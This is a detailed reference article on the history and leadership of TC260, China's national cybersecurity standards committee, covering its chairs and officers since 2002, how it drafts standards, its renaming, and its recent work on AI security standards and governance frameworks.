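# Who has led TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, since 2002

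## What TC260 is and who led its first committee, 2002–2015

TC260 is the national committee that drafts China's standards on cybersecurity and data security, and increasingly on the security of artificial intelligence. Its full name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that oversees national standards. The committee dates from 15 April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, an entry in the cyber policy database of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The entry's title is the committee's original name, and "cybersecurity" was added later.

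A chair, several vice-chairs and a secretary-general lead the committee. Since 2016 the chair has been a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator. Much less is documented about the first committee, which sat from 2002 until January 2016. UNIDIR gives its founding date. *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a report by the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), which represents American technology firms in China, puts its size at 48 members. Neither source names anyone who led it.

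### How a national technical committee works

A Chinese technical committee is a group of people from many organisations and has no legal personality. According to *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for prospective members, SAC approves each national committee, which then plans, drafts and reviews the standards in its field. A national committee has at least 25 members, including one chair and several vice-chairs. Producers, businesses, users, consumers and public-interest bodies are supposed to have seats. Candidates need their employer's recommendation, at least five years' work in the field and, as a rule, a senior professional title or an equivalent post.

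SAC manages and coordinates the technical committees, according to Standards Portal's *Key organizations*, and sets out a new committee's leadership in a composition plan. For example, its plan for TC622, a committee on mechanical energy storage, lists 52 members with their employers. The chair comes from China Southern Power Grid, a state-owned electricity company, and there are five vice-chairs, a secretary-general and three deputy secretaries-general. The plan assigns the secretariat to the grid company's research institute, daily oversight of the committee to Guangdong province's market regulator, and professional guidance to an electricity industry association. ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016) described draft rules under which SAC could close a committee, and other authorities could do so with SAC's approval.

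Where a ministry has a strong interest in the field, its officials often take the top seats. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released the new membership list of TC114, the committee for car standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports in *SAC/TC114 (Auto) Renewed its Committee Membership* that an MIIT director-general chairs the new committee and that the deputies include officials of the police and transport ministries. SESEC also reports that another committee, TC508, is chaired by an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the agency that now uses the SAC name. A different SAMR official announced that committee's new membership and handed out the certificates.

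The chair heads the committee and the vice-chairs assist. Vice-chair seats also give other ministries a place in the leadership, as at TC114. The secretariat does the daily work. The secretariat rules of a subcommittee on marine surveying, 海洋标委会调查技术分会's *秘书处工作细则*, describe the secretariat as a standing office inside a host institute, which provides rooms and money, includes the office's work in its own plans and has administrative authority over it. The secretary-general runs the office under the chair's leadership. The host institute nominates a technical expert for the post, the ministry-level body in charge of the field vets the nominee, and SAC gives final approval.

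A secretary-general therefore answers to the chair on committee business and to the host institute as an employer. This is also true at TC260, whose host is the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). In the lecture *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展*, Hong (2023), a scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, listed a chair from the central cyberspace office, vice-chairs from several government bodies and a secretary-general from CESI. The office that handles the drafts can stay at CESI when the chair changes.

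### From proposal to published standard

The current procedure comes from rules that SAMR issued in September 2022 and that took effect on 1 March 2023. SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* (2022) translates them in full. They replaced measures of August 1990, which were in force for the whole life of the first committee, so the time limits below should not be read back into its years. A recommended standard now passes through these steps:

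1. A government department, company, association or citizen proposes a standard to the technical committee. The committee assesses the need for it and whether it is feasible, then sends the proposal to the relevant ministry or industry association for review. An application goes to SAC with a first draft attached.
2. A specialist review body evaluates the application for SAC, which also invites public comment, generally for at least 30 days. SAC then issues a project plan or explains its refusal.
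3. A drafting group writes a version for comment. Its explanatory notes cover the tests it ran, comparable foreign standards and its handling of serious objections.
4. The public has at least 60 days, as a general rule, to comment on the draft.
5. The committee revises the text and reviews it at a meeting. A draft that fails goes back for amendment and a second review, and if no consensus is possible the committee can ask to end the project.
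6. The approved text goes through the ministry or association to SAC. A specialist body checks both the procedure and the content, and SAC approves the standard, numbers it and announces it.

A standard should take no more than 18 months to go from project plan to final submission, with one possible extension of up to six months. After publication, the committee must review it, generally within five years, and recommend keeping, revising or repealing it.

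TC260 has its own rules for drafting standards, which SESEC (2019) published in English. One "leading organization" takes charge of each standard and has 30 days to call for participants. Participants must belong to TC260's working groups, which are standing groups of organisations that each cover one field. The leading organisation must hold a drafting meeting at least every two months and circulate the text a week beforehand. Participants must submit their comments three days before the meeting. An organisation that changes its delegates more than three times, or misses two meetings in a row, counts as having left. After the comment period, the participants test whether the standard works in practice and report the results.

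The secretariat receives much of this paperwork, including the list of participants and the test report. It also sends a representative to the opening meeting and has the power to interpret the rules. The secretary-general's office therefore deals with a draft from the start, well before the committee meets to review it.

TC260's projects are at different stages of this process at any one time. For example, SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists a method for evaluating information about cyber threats at the public comment stage and a standard for grading the security of AI applications at the drafting stage.

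### GB, GB/T and the force of a recommendation

Chinese national standards are labeled GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended, followed by a serial number and a year. GB is short for the Chinese words for "national standard". For example, GB/T 47020-2026 is TC260's standard on the data format for a software bill of materials (an inventory of the components in a program). Most of TC260's standards are GB/T, including five of the first six entries in SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026). The exception, GB 46864-2025, sets technical requirements for erasing information from electronic products.

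The 2022 measures prohibit anyone from making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The same article only encourages the use of recommended standards, particularly in government procurement, infrastructure and public services. A state contract may therefore require a supplier to meet a standard that is otherwise voluntary.

SAMR's 2020 measures on mandatory national standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*) reserve them for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, national security and the environment. Each standard needs a named government department to supervise compliance and a basis in existing law or regulation for punishing violations. Ministries propose these standards and organise the drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorises another body to do so. A technical committee such as TC260 drafts and reviews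 them only when a ministry asks, and it cannot make a recommended standard mandatory by its own vote.

A law can give a recommended standard much of the force of a mandatory one without changing its GB/T prefix. The clearest example in TC260's field is classified protection, a scheme that grades networks and information systems and sets stronger security requirements for higher grades. Hong places the scheme under the Cybersecurity Law, but the method for assigning grades is in GB/T 22240-2020, one of 26 TC260 standards that SESEC (2020) listed after their release in April 2020. An operator who ignores this guideline breaks no rule on standards, but it still has to grade its systems, and the guideline is the national text on how to do so. Regulators can also use a GB/T standard to judge whether a company has met a general legal duty.

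This practice goes back to the first committee's time. The 2020 guideline replaced one from 2008, when the scheme was still called classified protection of *information security*.

### The first committee

SAC was new when TC260 was set up. In 2001 the State Council decided to merge two bureaus, one for quality supervision and one for border inspection, into a single quality agency. That August, its General Office issued a notice that set out the new agency's functions and put SAC, which the agency would manage, in charge of administering standards. TC260 was set up eight months later.

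Neither UNIDIR nor USITO explains why information security needed a committee of its own, and neither lists the first working groups. A standard from the period offers a clue to the reason. SAC's *信息安全技术 术语* (2010), a glossary of information security terms with the number GB/T 25069-2010, states in its foreword that TC260 proposed it and has charge of it. The foreword then lists the main drafting bodies:

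- CESI;
- the information security evaluation and certification centre of the People's Liberation Army;
- the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry;
- a national testing centre for information security products, apparently the body now called the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC);
- a state institute for secrecy technology;
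- the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- a Beijing engineering centre for "knowledge security".

Even a glossary involved the army, the police, the secrecy system, product testers and academic computer scientists. No single ministry was responsible for all of these areas, so the committee may have been created to give these bodies one place to agree on terms and tests. This is an inference from who drafted the glossary eight years after the founding, and a founding document might give a different reason.

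The same foreword is the best available evidence of which parts of the state took part in the first committee's work, but it is not a membership list. An institute could help draft a standard without its parent ministry holding a vice-chair's seat. The foreword also lists ten drafters without committee titles, so it does not identify the leaders.

According to USITO, companies held a smaller share of the seats on the first committee, which had 48 members, than on the second, which had 81. The second committee included four foreign firms, the first to receive full membership at committee level, so no foreign company had that status on the first committee.

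No source has been found for the names or posts of the first chair, vice-chairs and secretary-general. According to USITO, the secretariat was within CESI in January 2016, and the 2010 glossary lists CESI first among its drafting bodies. If CESI was the host from the beginning, and TC260 followed the usual practice of letting the host nominate the secretary-general, the first one probably came from CESI. There is no comparable evidence about the chair, and CAC's later role does not establish that an internet regulator held the post in 2002.

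Changes of leadership before 2016 are just as unclear, though there were probably some, since the first committee lasted thirteen years and nine months and officials would ordinarily have retired or moved to other posts in that time. TC114's terms, by comparison, ran for five years each, and on that schedule TC260 would have had two new committees by 2012. A biography that calls someone chair of TC260 in, say, 2005 would not show who held the office in 2002 or in 2015. The most useful source would be SAC's notice of the committee's founding, if it names the officers and their employers as the plan for TC622 does, together with any later notice replacing those officers.

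## The 2016 committee: a CAC chair and seven vice-chairs

TC260's second committee first met in Beijing on 14 January 2016. USITO, citing a report on SAC's website, gives the fullest account of the meeting. Wang Xiujun, a deputy head of the CAC, presided and became the committee's chair. Two ministers gave speeches: Lu Wei, head of the CAC, and Zhi Shuping, head of the General Administration of Quality Supervision, Inspection and Quarantine (AQSIQ), which then managed SAC.

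Lu described cybersecurity standards as the foundation of the internet's development and said that the CAC and AQSIQ would use standards together to improve security. Zhi set the committee three tasks:

1. Plan the standards as a system, with a roadmap and with standards that complement cybersecurity laws and regulations.
2. Speed up drafting for critical information infrastructure (the networks and systems on which essential services depend), cybersecurity review, trusted identity online, industrial information security, big data and privacy.
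3. Take part in international rule-making, to increase China's influence there and bring about wider use of Chinese standards abroad.

TC260 soon turned the second task into a work programme. On 26 February it called for project proposals. The priorities in USITO's *TC260 Seeks Cybersecurity National Standards Proposals* (2016) include everything on Zhi's list, as well as cloud computing, smart cities and encryption.

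Wang's chairmanship probably lasted about two years. By 2 February 2018 another CAC deputy head, Yang Xiaowei, was setting TC260's tasks for the year, according to USITO's *TC 260 Introduces Work for 2018* (2018).

### The seven vice-chairs' seats

USITO lists the seven bodies with a vice-chair's seat and says their officials were at director-general level, but it doesn't name them. Other sources suggest a name only for the CAC's seat.

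- The CAC had a vice-chair as well as the chair, and so held two of the top eight posts. Its interest was in standards that would apply across ministries, since Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law put it in charge of coordinating cybersecurity work. Its vice-chair was probably Zhao Zeliang. A Hong Kong Government photo caption from April 2016 gives Zhao's post as director-general of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, which fits the rank. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao* calls Zhao a vice-chair of TC260, but that meeting took place in October 2018 or later, so it does not prove that Zhao had the seat from the start.
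- MIIT regulates telecoms and internet companies. Its cybersecurity bureau planned security inspections in both industries and a set of telecom security rules with standards to go with them, according to USITO's *MIIT Zeroes In On Telecoms and Internet for Cybersecurity Work*. National standards that conflicted with those rules would have made them harder to enforce.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs classified protection, the network-grading scheme that relies on TC260's standards. The scheme was already about a decade old when the Cybersecurity Law appeared, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2020). The ministry also has a standards committee of its own. When TC260 announced 17 new projects in February 2024, SESEC noted that most of the technical specifications among them had counterparts in that committee's standards for the sector.
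- CNITSEC tests the security of IT products, and it needs agreed criteria to test against. Its seat let people who apply the standards in a laboratory help to shape them.
- The State Encryption Management Bureau regulates encryption, which TC260 had made a priority in its February call. Standards on identity and data protection often involve encryption too, so the bureau had reason to follow drafts outside its own field.
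- The Certification and Accreditation Administration oversees the bodies that certify products. In May 2016 TC260 members met to study a speech by President Xi Jinping on cybersecurity. According to USITO's *TC260 Sets Focus Based on President Xi's Recent Cybersecurity Meeting*, one of their aims was to revise the testing and certification standards so that all security products would face the same criteria.
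- The State Secrecy Bureau protects state secrets, including those on government networks. Chinese policy documents call these classified networks, and they are a separate matter from the police ministry's classified protection scheme. The bureau's interest is in strict requirements for any system that holds secrets.

Six of the seven vice-chair seats therefore went to regulators and one to a technical evaluation body, CNITSEC. None went to a company or university. The regulators' responsibilities overlapped, most obviously in telecoms, where networks had to satisfy both MIIT and the police. As a vice-minister, Wang outranked all seven vice-chairs, which would have helped settle disputes between their ministries, although no source describes one.

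The secretary-general was Gao Lin, a vice-president of CESI. Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, lists CESI among the standards bodies under MIIT. So although the CAC held the chair, an institute under MIIT ran the committee's daily work. Gao had at least one deputy, Liu Xiangang, who met European companies six days after the January meeting.

Beijing Review's *China Issues Regulation to Tighten Cyber Security* (2016), a reprint of a story by the state news agency Xinhua, calls Gao "secretary general of the SAC". This appears to be a mistake for secretary general of TC260.

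### What CAC control changed

TC260 remained a SAC technical committee, but SAC and the CAC now supervised it jointly, according to Stratford and Luo, writing on a law firm's blog in December 2016. The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says that TC260 reports to the CAC. Neither source cites a legal text that transferred the committee to the CAC. The CAC's authority over it may have come only from holding the chair, at least until August 2016, when a policy document set out TC260's role.

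The CAC, AQSIQ and SAC jointly issued that document, which is dated 12 August 2016 and titled 关于加强国家网络安全标准化工作的若干意见 ("Several Opinions on Strengthening National Cybersecurity Standardization"). It has 19 articles in seven parts and aims to create a unified and authoritative system of standards, according to China Justice Observer's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization* (2016).

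The opinions made TC260 solely responsible for reviewing, approving and releasing national cybersecurity standards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *China Releases Guidelines to Strengthen Cybersecurity Standardisation* (2016). The summary probably overstates the committee's power. SAC was one of the three bodies that issued the opinions, and under the 2022 measures SAC still approves and numbers national standards. More likely, every national cybersecurity standard has to go through TC260 before it reaches SAC, so no other committee can submit a competing one. Ministries could still write standards for their own sectors, as the police ministry's committee did.

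The opinions also called for mandatory national standards for critical infrastructure and classified networks. Mayer Brown saw this as a way to end differences in local practice, and Gao told Xinhua that unified standards would reduce the burden on companies. But Chinese standards policy as a whole was moving away from mandatory standards at the time. In *China Challenges to U.S. Commerce*, Sacks (2019) told a US Senate subcommittee that the government had downgraded more than 1,000 national standards from mandatory to recommended in 2017.

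Sacks added that the pressure to meet recommended standards extends beyond state contracts, because some other customers will not buy a product without the matching certificate. Control of TC260 was therefore valuable to the CAC even if the committee never wrote a mandatory standard.

China's legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law on 7 November 2016, ten months after Wang became chair of TC260, and it took effect the following June. Article 8 put the CAC's coordinating role into statute. The law's duties are broad, and companies needed more detail to carry them out. For example, Article 37 requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China, but the law did not define important data or specify how an operator should assess a transfer abroad. The government drafted measures on these assessments, and TC260 drafted an accompanying standard.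 According to CMS's *Draft cybersecurity law standards are published to guide the practice* (2017), TC260 released the standard for comment in the last week of August 2017, together with drafts on removing identifying details from personal data and on inspecting critical infrastructure.

TC260 had begun this work well before the law took effect. On 21 December 2016, about six weeks after the vote, it published seven drafts, including a specification on personal information and a guide to classified protection. Its guide for new projects, published on 11 January 2017, based the year's priorities on both the law and the August opinions. At that point TC260's standards were the most concrete and detailed guidance on how to implement the law, according to USITO's *TC260 Prioritizes Security Standards for CSL* (2017). A year after Zhi had asked for standards that complement legislation, they were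 the committee's main work.

### The first foreign full members

Most of the new committee's 81 members were Chinese officials and representatives of domestic technology companies. In August 2016, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the discussions, identified the four foreign companies on the committee as Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM. An extract in CircleID's *China Taking Steps to Show it is Responsive to Foreign Concerns* (2016) says that these companies could now take an active part in drafting, whereas foreign companies had previously been observers. Microsoft and Cisco confirmed their membership to the trade publication SC Magazine, and Intel and IBM did not respond.

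All four companies are American. European firms also wanted access, and the European Chamber of Commerce in China discussed it with Liu Xiangang and two engineers from the secretariat on 20 January 2016, according to the chamber's *Meeting with National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee (TC260)* (2016).

There is some evidence that the process opened up. All seven of TC260's working groups had met at least once by late August, so the new members joined a committee already at work. In May, its group on trusted computing (hardware-based checks that a machine is running the software it should) co-sponsored a summit in Beijing with an international industry body, according to the programme of the Trusted Computing Group's *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016). Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, saw "encouraging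 signs" that China was recognising the international nature of the technology supply chain, according to the institute's *Bruce McConnell Discusses China's Cyber Control* (2016).

China may also have had an economic reason to let foreign companies take part. In SC Magazine's *China allows foreign tech firms to participate in creating cybersecurity standards*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that officials worried that standards designed to keep Western companies out would eventually make Chinese companies less competitive globally. McConnell told the magazine that it was "too soon" to speak of a major shift.

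Only four of the committee's 81 members, about 5%, were foreign companies, and none of them was a vice-chair. They could explain a problem to the other members, but they could not block a draft without support from many Chinese members.

The committee's first public test was over source code, the human-readable text of a program. TC260 was drafting standards to rate how "secure and controllable" IT products were, and foreign companies feared that they would have to hand over their code to get a good rating. In late 2016 TC260 published comments from companies, government agencies and experts. According to The Washington Times (2016), Microsoft argued that sharing source code proves only that the code exists, and Intel warned that disclosure would harm innovation and make products less secure. Microsoft offered to let officials inspect its code at a "Transparency Center" in Beijing instead,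 but TC260's staff marked the proposal "not accepted".

The American members seem to have changed little on the issue that mattered most to them, because the demand for source code appears to have survived. In December 2016 the European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* identified three of the drafts as covering processors, operating systems and office software. In March 2019 Sacks described a security assessment that required suppliers of the same three kinds of product to submit source code and design documents.

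This is a single, unusually sensitive dispute. Foreign members may have had more success with technical details in other standards, where a changed definition or test method would attract no press coverage. The European Chamber's submission also shows that an organisation could comment on a draft without belonging to the committee. Full members gained a place in the committee's own discussions, but there are no public minutes to show how they used it.

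Foreign-invested companies now take part in 821 of China's national standardization technical committees, or 61.4% of the total, according to SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees*. But membership does not guarantee a part in the decisions. In the US-China Business Council's *Standards Setting in China*, companies complained of ad hoc meetings that excluded them, working groups they could not join and comment periods too short to be useful. The council was describing Chinese standards bodies in general. It also complained that companies never learn what became of their comments, but in the source-code dispute TC260 did answer Microsoft, with a refusal.

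## CAC chairs after Wang Xiujun and the change of name

Yang Xiaowei probably chaired TC260 between Wang Xiujun and Zhao Zeliang. Zhao was head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau in 2016 and became chair of TC260 later. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, then took over by 8 December 2024, when Wang Jingtao spoke as chairman at a meeting that SESEC attended (SESEC, 2024), and probably still holds the post. Only Wang Xiujun's appointment date is known, so the table gives dates on which, according to a source, each person led the committee.

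| Chair | Post at the CAC | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xiujun | Deputy head | Became chair on 14 January 2016 | USITO |
| Yang Xiaowei (probable) | Deputy head | Was setting TC260's tasks for the year by 2 February 2018 | USITO |
| Zhao Zeliang | Deputy director, apparently until October 2023 | "Director of TC260" at a meeting on 1–4 November 2023 | SESEC |
| Wang Jingtao | Deputy director since October 2023 | Chair on 8 December 2024, in April 2025 and on 31 March 2026 | SESEC |

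### From Zhao Zeliang to Wang Jingtao

Zhao rose through the committee. According to USITO, Zhao was a vice-chair at the Qingdao conference, held in October 2018 or later, and was already the CAC's chief engineer and head of its cybersecurity bureau. Zhao was a deputy director of the CAC by 10 May 2021, and gave a keynote speech at TC260's plenary in Wuhan, as did Tian Shihong, the director of SAC.

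SESEC gave Zhao no TC260 title in its report on the Wuhan plenary. But CAC deputy directors had held the chair since 2016, and the vice-chairs were a rank lower, so Zhao had probably moved up to chair by then. Zhao's speech also set a direction for the whole committee. Zhao wanted cybersecurity standards to fit with the rules for online platforms, and wanted research into the standards that the three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information would need.

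Firmer evidence comes from November 2023, when SESEC called Zhao "the Director of TC260" in a report on another meeting in Wuhan. The Chinese title for a committee's chair, 主任委员, literally means "director member", so "Director" here almost certainly means chair.

By then Zhao had apparently left the post of CAC deputy director, in the same round of changes that brought in Wang Jingtao. The State Council appointed Wang a deputy director on 17 October 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2023). If so, Zhao was still chairing TC260 two weeks after leaving the CAC post. The committee's chair may not change automatically when the CAC post does, or SESEC may have used a slightly outdated title.

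Wang therefore became chair between November 2023 and 8 December 2024. TC260 held another large meeting earlier in 2024, and a report naming its main speaker could narrow the range.

Unlike Zhao, Wang came from outside the CAC. Wang was born in August 1971, has a master's degree in engineering, and was chief engineer and then deputy head of the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's conference biography, *H.E. Wang Jingtao*. That agency appears to be the State Secrecy Bureau under another English name. If so, it was one of the seven bodies with a vice-chair's seat in 2016, but there is no evidence that Wang ever held the seat.

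Sources last describe Wang Jingtao as chair on 31 March 2026. He was still a deputy director of the CAC on 28 August, when he helped open a big data expo in Guiyang (新浪科技, *王京涛出席2026中国国际大数据产业博览会开幕式*, 2026), and on 2 November, when he visited the security company 360's stand at an internet fair in Wuzhen (中金在线, *中央网信办副主任王京涛一行莅临360乌镇展区，聚焦AI应用与安全攻防创新成果*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no source names a successor at TC260.

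### What the chair does in public

The chair's most visible job is to speak at Standards Week, a multi-day gathering with a plenary session and working group meetings. TC260 has organised it since 2017, normally twice a year. The one in Haikou in December 2024 drew more than 900 experts from over 300 organisations.

In the Haikou speech, Wang called for faster work on standards for data classification, audits of how companies handle personal information, labels for AI-generated content, and critical information infrastructure, including a method for deciding where such infrastructure begins and ends. Wang also asked the committee to prepare for a 2025 meeting in China of SC 27, the international committee for information security standards.

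At least one of these standards, GB/T 46903-2025 on personal information audits, came out the following year (SESEC, *SACTC260 Standards List*, 2026). It was already in draft when Wang spoke, and it moved to its next stage in a working group meeting that same week. Wang used the speech to tell members which existing projects the CAC wanted first.

The next Standards Week took place in Suzhou from 15 to 17 April 2025. There, according to SESEC, Wang gave TC260 four broader directions:

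1. Cover the whole field of cybersecurity and contribute to a national cybersecurity framework.
2. Emphasise the "binding power" of standards, to support the implementation of laws and policies.
3. Balance development and security, so that new industries grow well.
4. Stay open and innovative, promote China's ideas on governing cyberspace and help to write international rules.

Wang linked them to the planning calendar. The year 2025 was both the last year of China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the year for planning the 15th.

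The second direction is the most interesting because most of TC260's standards are only recommended. Wang may have wanted more mandatory standards, or more use of recommended ones in enforcing the law. SESEC's summary fits either reading. Some evidence supports the first. Experts in Suzhou discussed how to erase data securely from electronic products, and the mandatory standard on that subject, GB 46864-2025, followed within the year. In March 2026 a vice-president of CESI explained the standard at the next Standards Week.

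The chair speaks alongside officials from the host city and from SAMR. In Suzhou, party secretary Liu Xiaotao promised local work on data exports and cybersecurity training. The March 2026 agenda listed a ten-minute speech by Wang, between those of the party secretary of Zhuhai and a deputy director of SAMR's standards department. Members learn from these speeches what the CAC wants, but the working groups discuss the drafts over the following days.

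Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, spoke at the September 2025 plenary in Kunming, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming*, which does not name Wang as a speaker. Sun called for using standards to promote development, manage security, strengthen governance and cooperate internationally, a message close to Wang's in April.

Wang's absence from the list is a little surprising, since this was the most international of these meetings. More than 30 foreign experts came from SC 27 and from SC 44, which works on privacy and consumer protection, and the chairs of both committees gave talks. Wang was still chairman, though, because SESEC's agenda for the following March lists Wang in that role again. Evidently the CAC can send someone else to speak for it when the chair does not.

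### The current vice-chairs

There is no public list of the current vice-chairs. The latest list is the one from January 2016, with seven institutions and no names.

Sun Weimin is the best guess for a current vice-chair. Zhao was the CAC's chief engineer when speaking in Qingdao as a vice-chair, and Sun held the same CAC post at the time of the Kunming meeting. Sun may also have taken over Zhao's committee seat, but SESEC mentioned only Sun's CAC title.

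TC260 should have had a new committee since 2016. If its terms last five years, like TC114's, the second committee's term would have ended in January 2021. The timing of the May 2021 plenary and the attendance of the head of SAC weakly suggest that a third committee began there. The head of SAC also attended when TC28, the information technology standards committee, began a new term in 2026. But SESEC described the 2021 meeting only as the first plenary of the year, and no source announces a new term for TC260 at any later meeting.

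A current TC260 list might look like the one for TC28. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* lists 114 people with their employers, including a chair from MIIT and five vice-chairs. Three of the vice-chairs come from MIIT departments, one from the Central Military Commission and one from the agency for defence science and industry. But SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* names a vice-chair who is not on the plan, Liu Hongsheng of SAC, so even an official roster of TC260 would need checking against reports of its meetings.

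### The secretaries-general after Gao Lin

Gao Lin of CESI was secretary-general in 2016. The next secretary-general on record is Yang Xudong, who gave a keynote speech in that role at the Kunming plenary on 14 September 2025. Someone else may have held the post in the years between. The post seems to have stayed with CESI until at least 2023, when Hong listed the secretary-general as coming from the institute.

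Yang may since have left TC260's secretariat. TC28's fifth committee, which first met on 29 May 2026, has a vice-chair called Yang Xudong from MIIT's Department of Electronic Information. This person was new to the role, because in July 2025 the department's representative among TC28's deputy chairs was Xu Wenli, according to SESEC. The timing would fit a move to the ministry after the Kunming meeting, and such a move would be easy to explain because CESI is under MIIT.

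The evidence does not show that the two are the same person. SESEC gives no career history for either, and different Chinese names can have the same spelling in Latin letters. If they are the same person, Yang has probably given up the TC260 post, since the institute that hosts a secretariat normally nominates the secretary-general, but Yang could have kept the title for a time while SAC approved a replacement.

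Yang is the last known secretary-general, as of September 2025, and it is uncertain who holds the post now. The agenda for the March 2026 Standards Week credits the last item of the plenary, the release of five technical reports, to "TC260 Secretariat" without naming anyone. The only named speaker from CESI was Guo Nan, a vice-president of the institute, as Gao had been in 2016, but the agenda gives Guo no post at TC260. Gao's former deputy, Liu Xiangang, is now also a vice-president of CESI, but he is a less likely candidate because he is secretary-general of TC28.

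### From information security to cybersecurity

TC260's original Chinese name was 全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee). Its new name, 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会, replaces 信息 (information) with 网络 (network). *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) used the new name for a July 2026 meeting. The full English title is now National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China. SESEC has also used "National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee", which is closer to the Chinese.

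The name probably changed between November 2023 and February 2024, though no official notice is available to confirm this. SESEC labelled the committee "SAC/TC260 (Cybersecurity)" in an item about a notice of 19 February 2024. The item seems to date from soon after the notice, because it says the new projects had no English titles yet.

The evidence for the earliest possible date of the name change is weaker. SESEC used the old name for the Wuhan meeting of November 2023, but it did so again in December 2024, when the new name had probably been in force for at least ten months. As late as February 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards* had the old name in its title and the new one in its text. An English report with the old name is therefore poor evidence that TC260 had not yet changed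 it. The likely period also overlaps with the handover from Zhao to Wang, so either could have been chair when the name changed.

The two terms overlap heavily. Information security means protecting information, whether it is on a server or on paper. 网络安全 is literally "network security", but the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, whose Chinese title uses the term, defines it to include keeping networks running and protecting the data on them. TC260's new name matched the language of the law and of the CAC. The joint opinions of August 2016 had already used 网络安全 in their title, and the classified protection scheme had been renamed in the same way by 2020.

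No published statement sets out a new formal scope for TC260, and its earlier work suggests that the renaming did not add a new field. By May 2021, under its old name, the committee already had a task force on big data security and a published specification on personal information.

The titles of its standards did change. In SESEC's list from April 2022, they still began with "Information security technology", even for a standard on how mobile apps collect personal information. Newer titles begin with either "Cybersecurity technology" or "Data security technology", and standards on personal information now usually use the second. Older standards keep their prefix until TC260 revises them. For example, in March 2026 members discussed a proposal to replace a 2022 standard on face recognition data, which would change the prefix from "Information security technology" to "Data security technology".

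The working groups changed over the same period. By December 2024 TC260 had a data group, WG8, and a special group on emerging technologies, neither of which was on SESEC's list in 2021. The assessment group's English name changed from "information security" in 2021 to "cybersecurity" by September 2025. A separate group for AI security, WG9, was meeting by March 2026.

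## How the committee took on AI, and who leads that work

TC260 had worked on AI for two years before WG9 first met in spring 2026. By then the committee had published security requirements for chatbots, several national standards and two versions of a framework on AI risks.

### The generative AI requirements and the 2025 standards

TC260's first detailed AI requirements date from 29 February 2024. They cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, and TC260 published them as a technical document numbered TC260-003. The document supported interim measures on generative AI that the CAC and six other bodies had put into force in August 2023. Under those measures, providers of public services that could sway opinion had to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The measures did not explain how to do the assessment, so TC260 supplied the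 tests:

- **Training data.** A provider had to sample a source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the material was illegal or harmful.
- **Answers.** The provider needed at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones.

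TC260-003 was not a national standard, so the committee could issue it without SAC's approval. It still mattered to companies because they had to submit the assessment with their filing.

A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025. Two related standards took effect on the same day. GB/T 45652-2025 covers the data used to train and fine-tune models, and GB/T 45674-2025 covers the annotation of that data. By March 2026 WG9 was discussing a translation of GB/T 45652-2025, according to SESEC's agenda.

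A mandatory AI standard, GB 45438-2025, had come into force two months earlier, on 1 September 2025. It sets out how to mark AI-generated content, with labels that people can see and with hidden data in the file. The CAC's measures on labelling took effect the same day. As with generative AI, the CAC imposed the duty to label and TC260 worked out the technical detail.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

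TC260 issued all three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and recommends responses. Each came out during National Cybersecurity Week, a public event held every September.

Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC, its four parts covered principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports that Gao Lin, head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called it one of the government's "landmark achievements". TC260's secretary-general in 2016 was also named Gao Lin. If they are the same person, Gao had moved from the institute that runs the secretariat to the regulator that chairs the committee.

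Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the overall structure but refined the classification and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control over AI.

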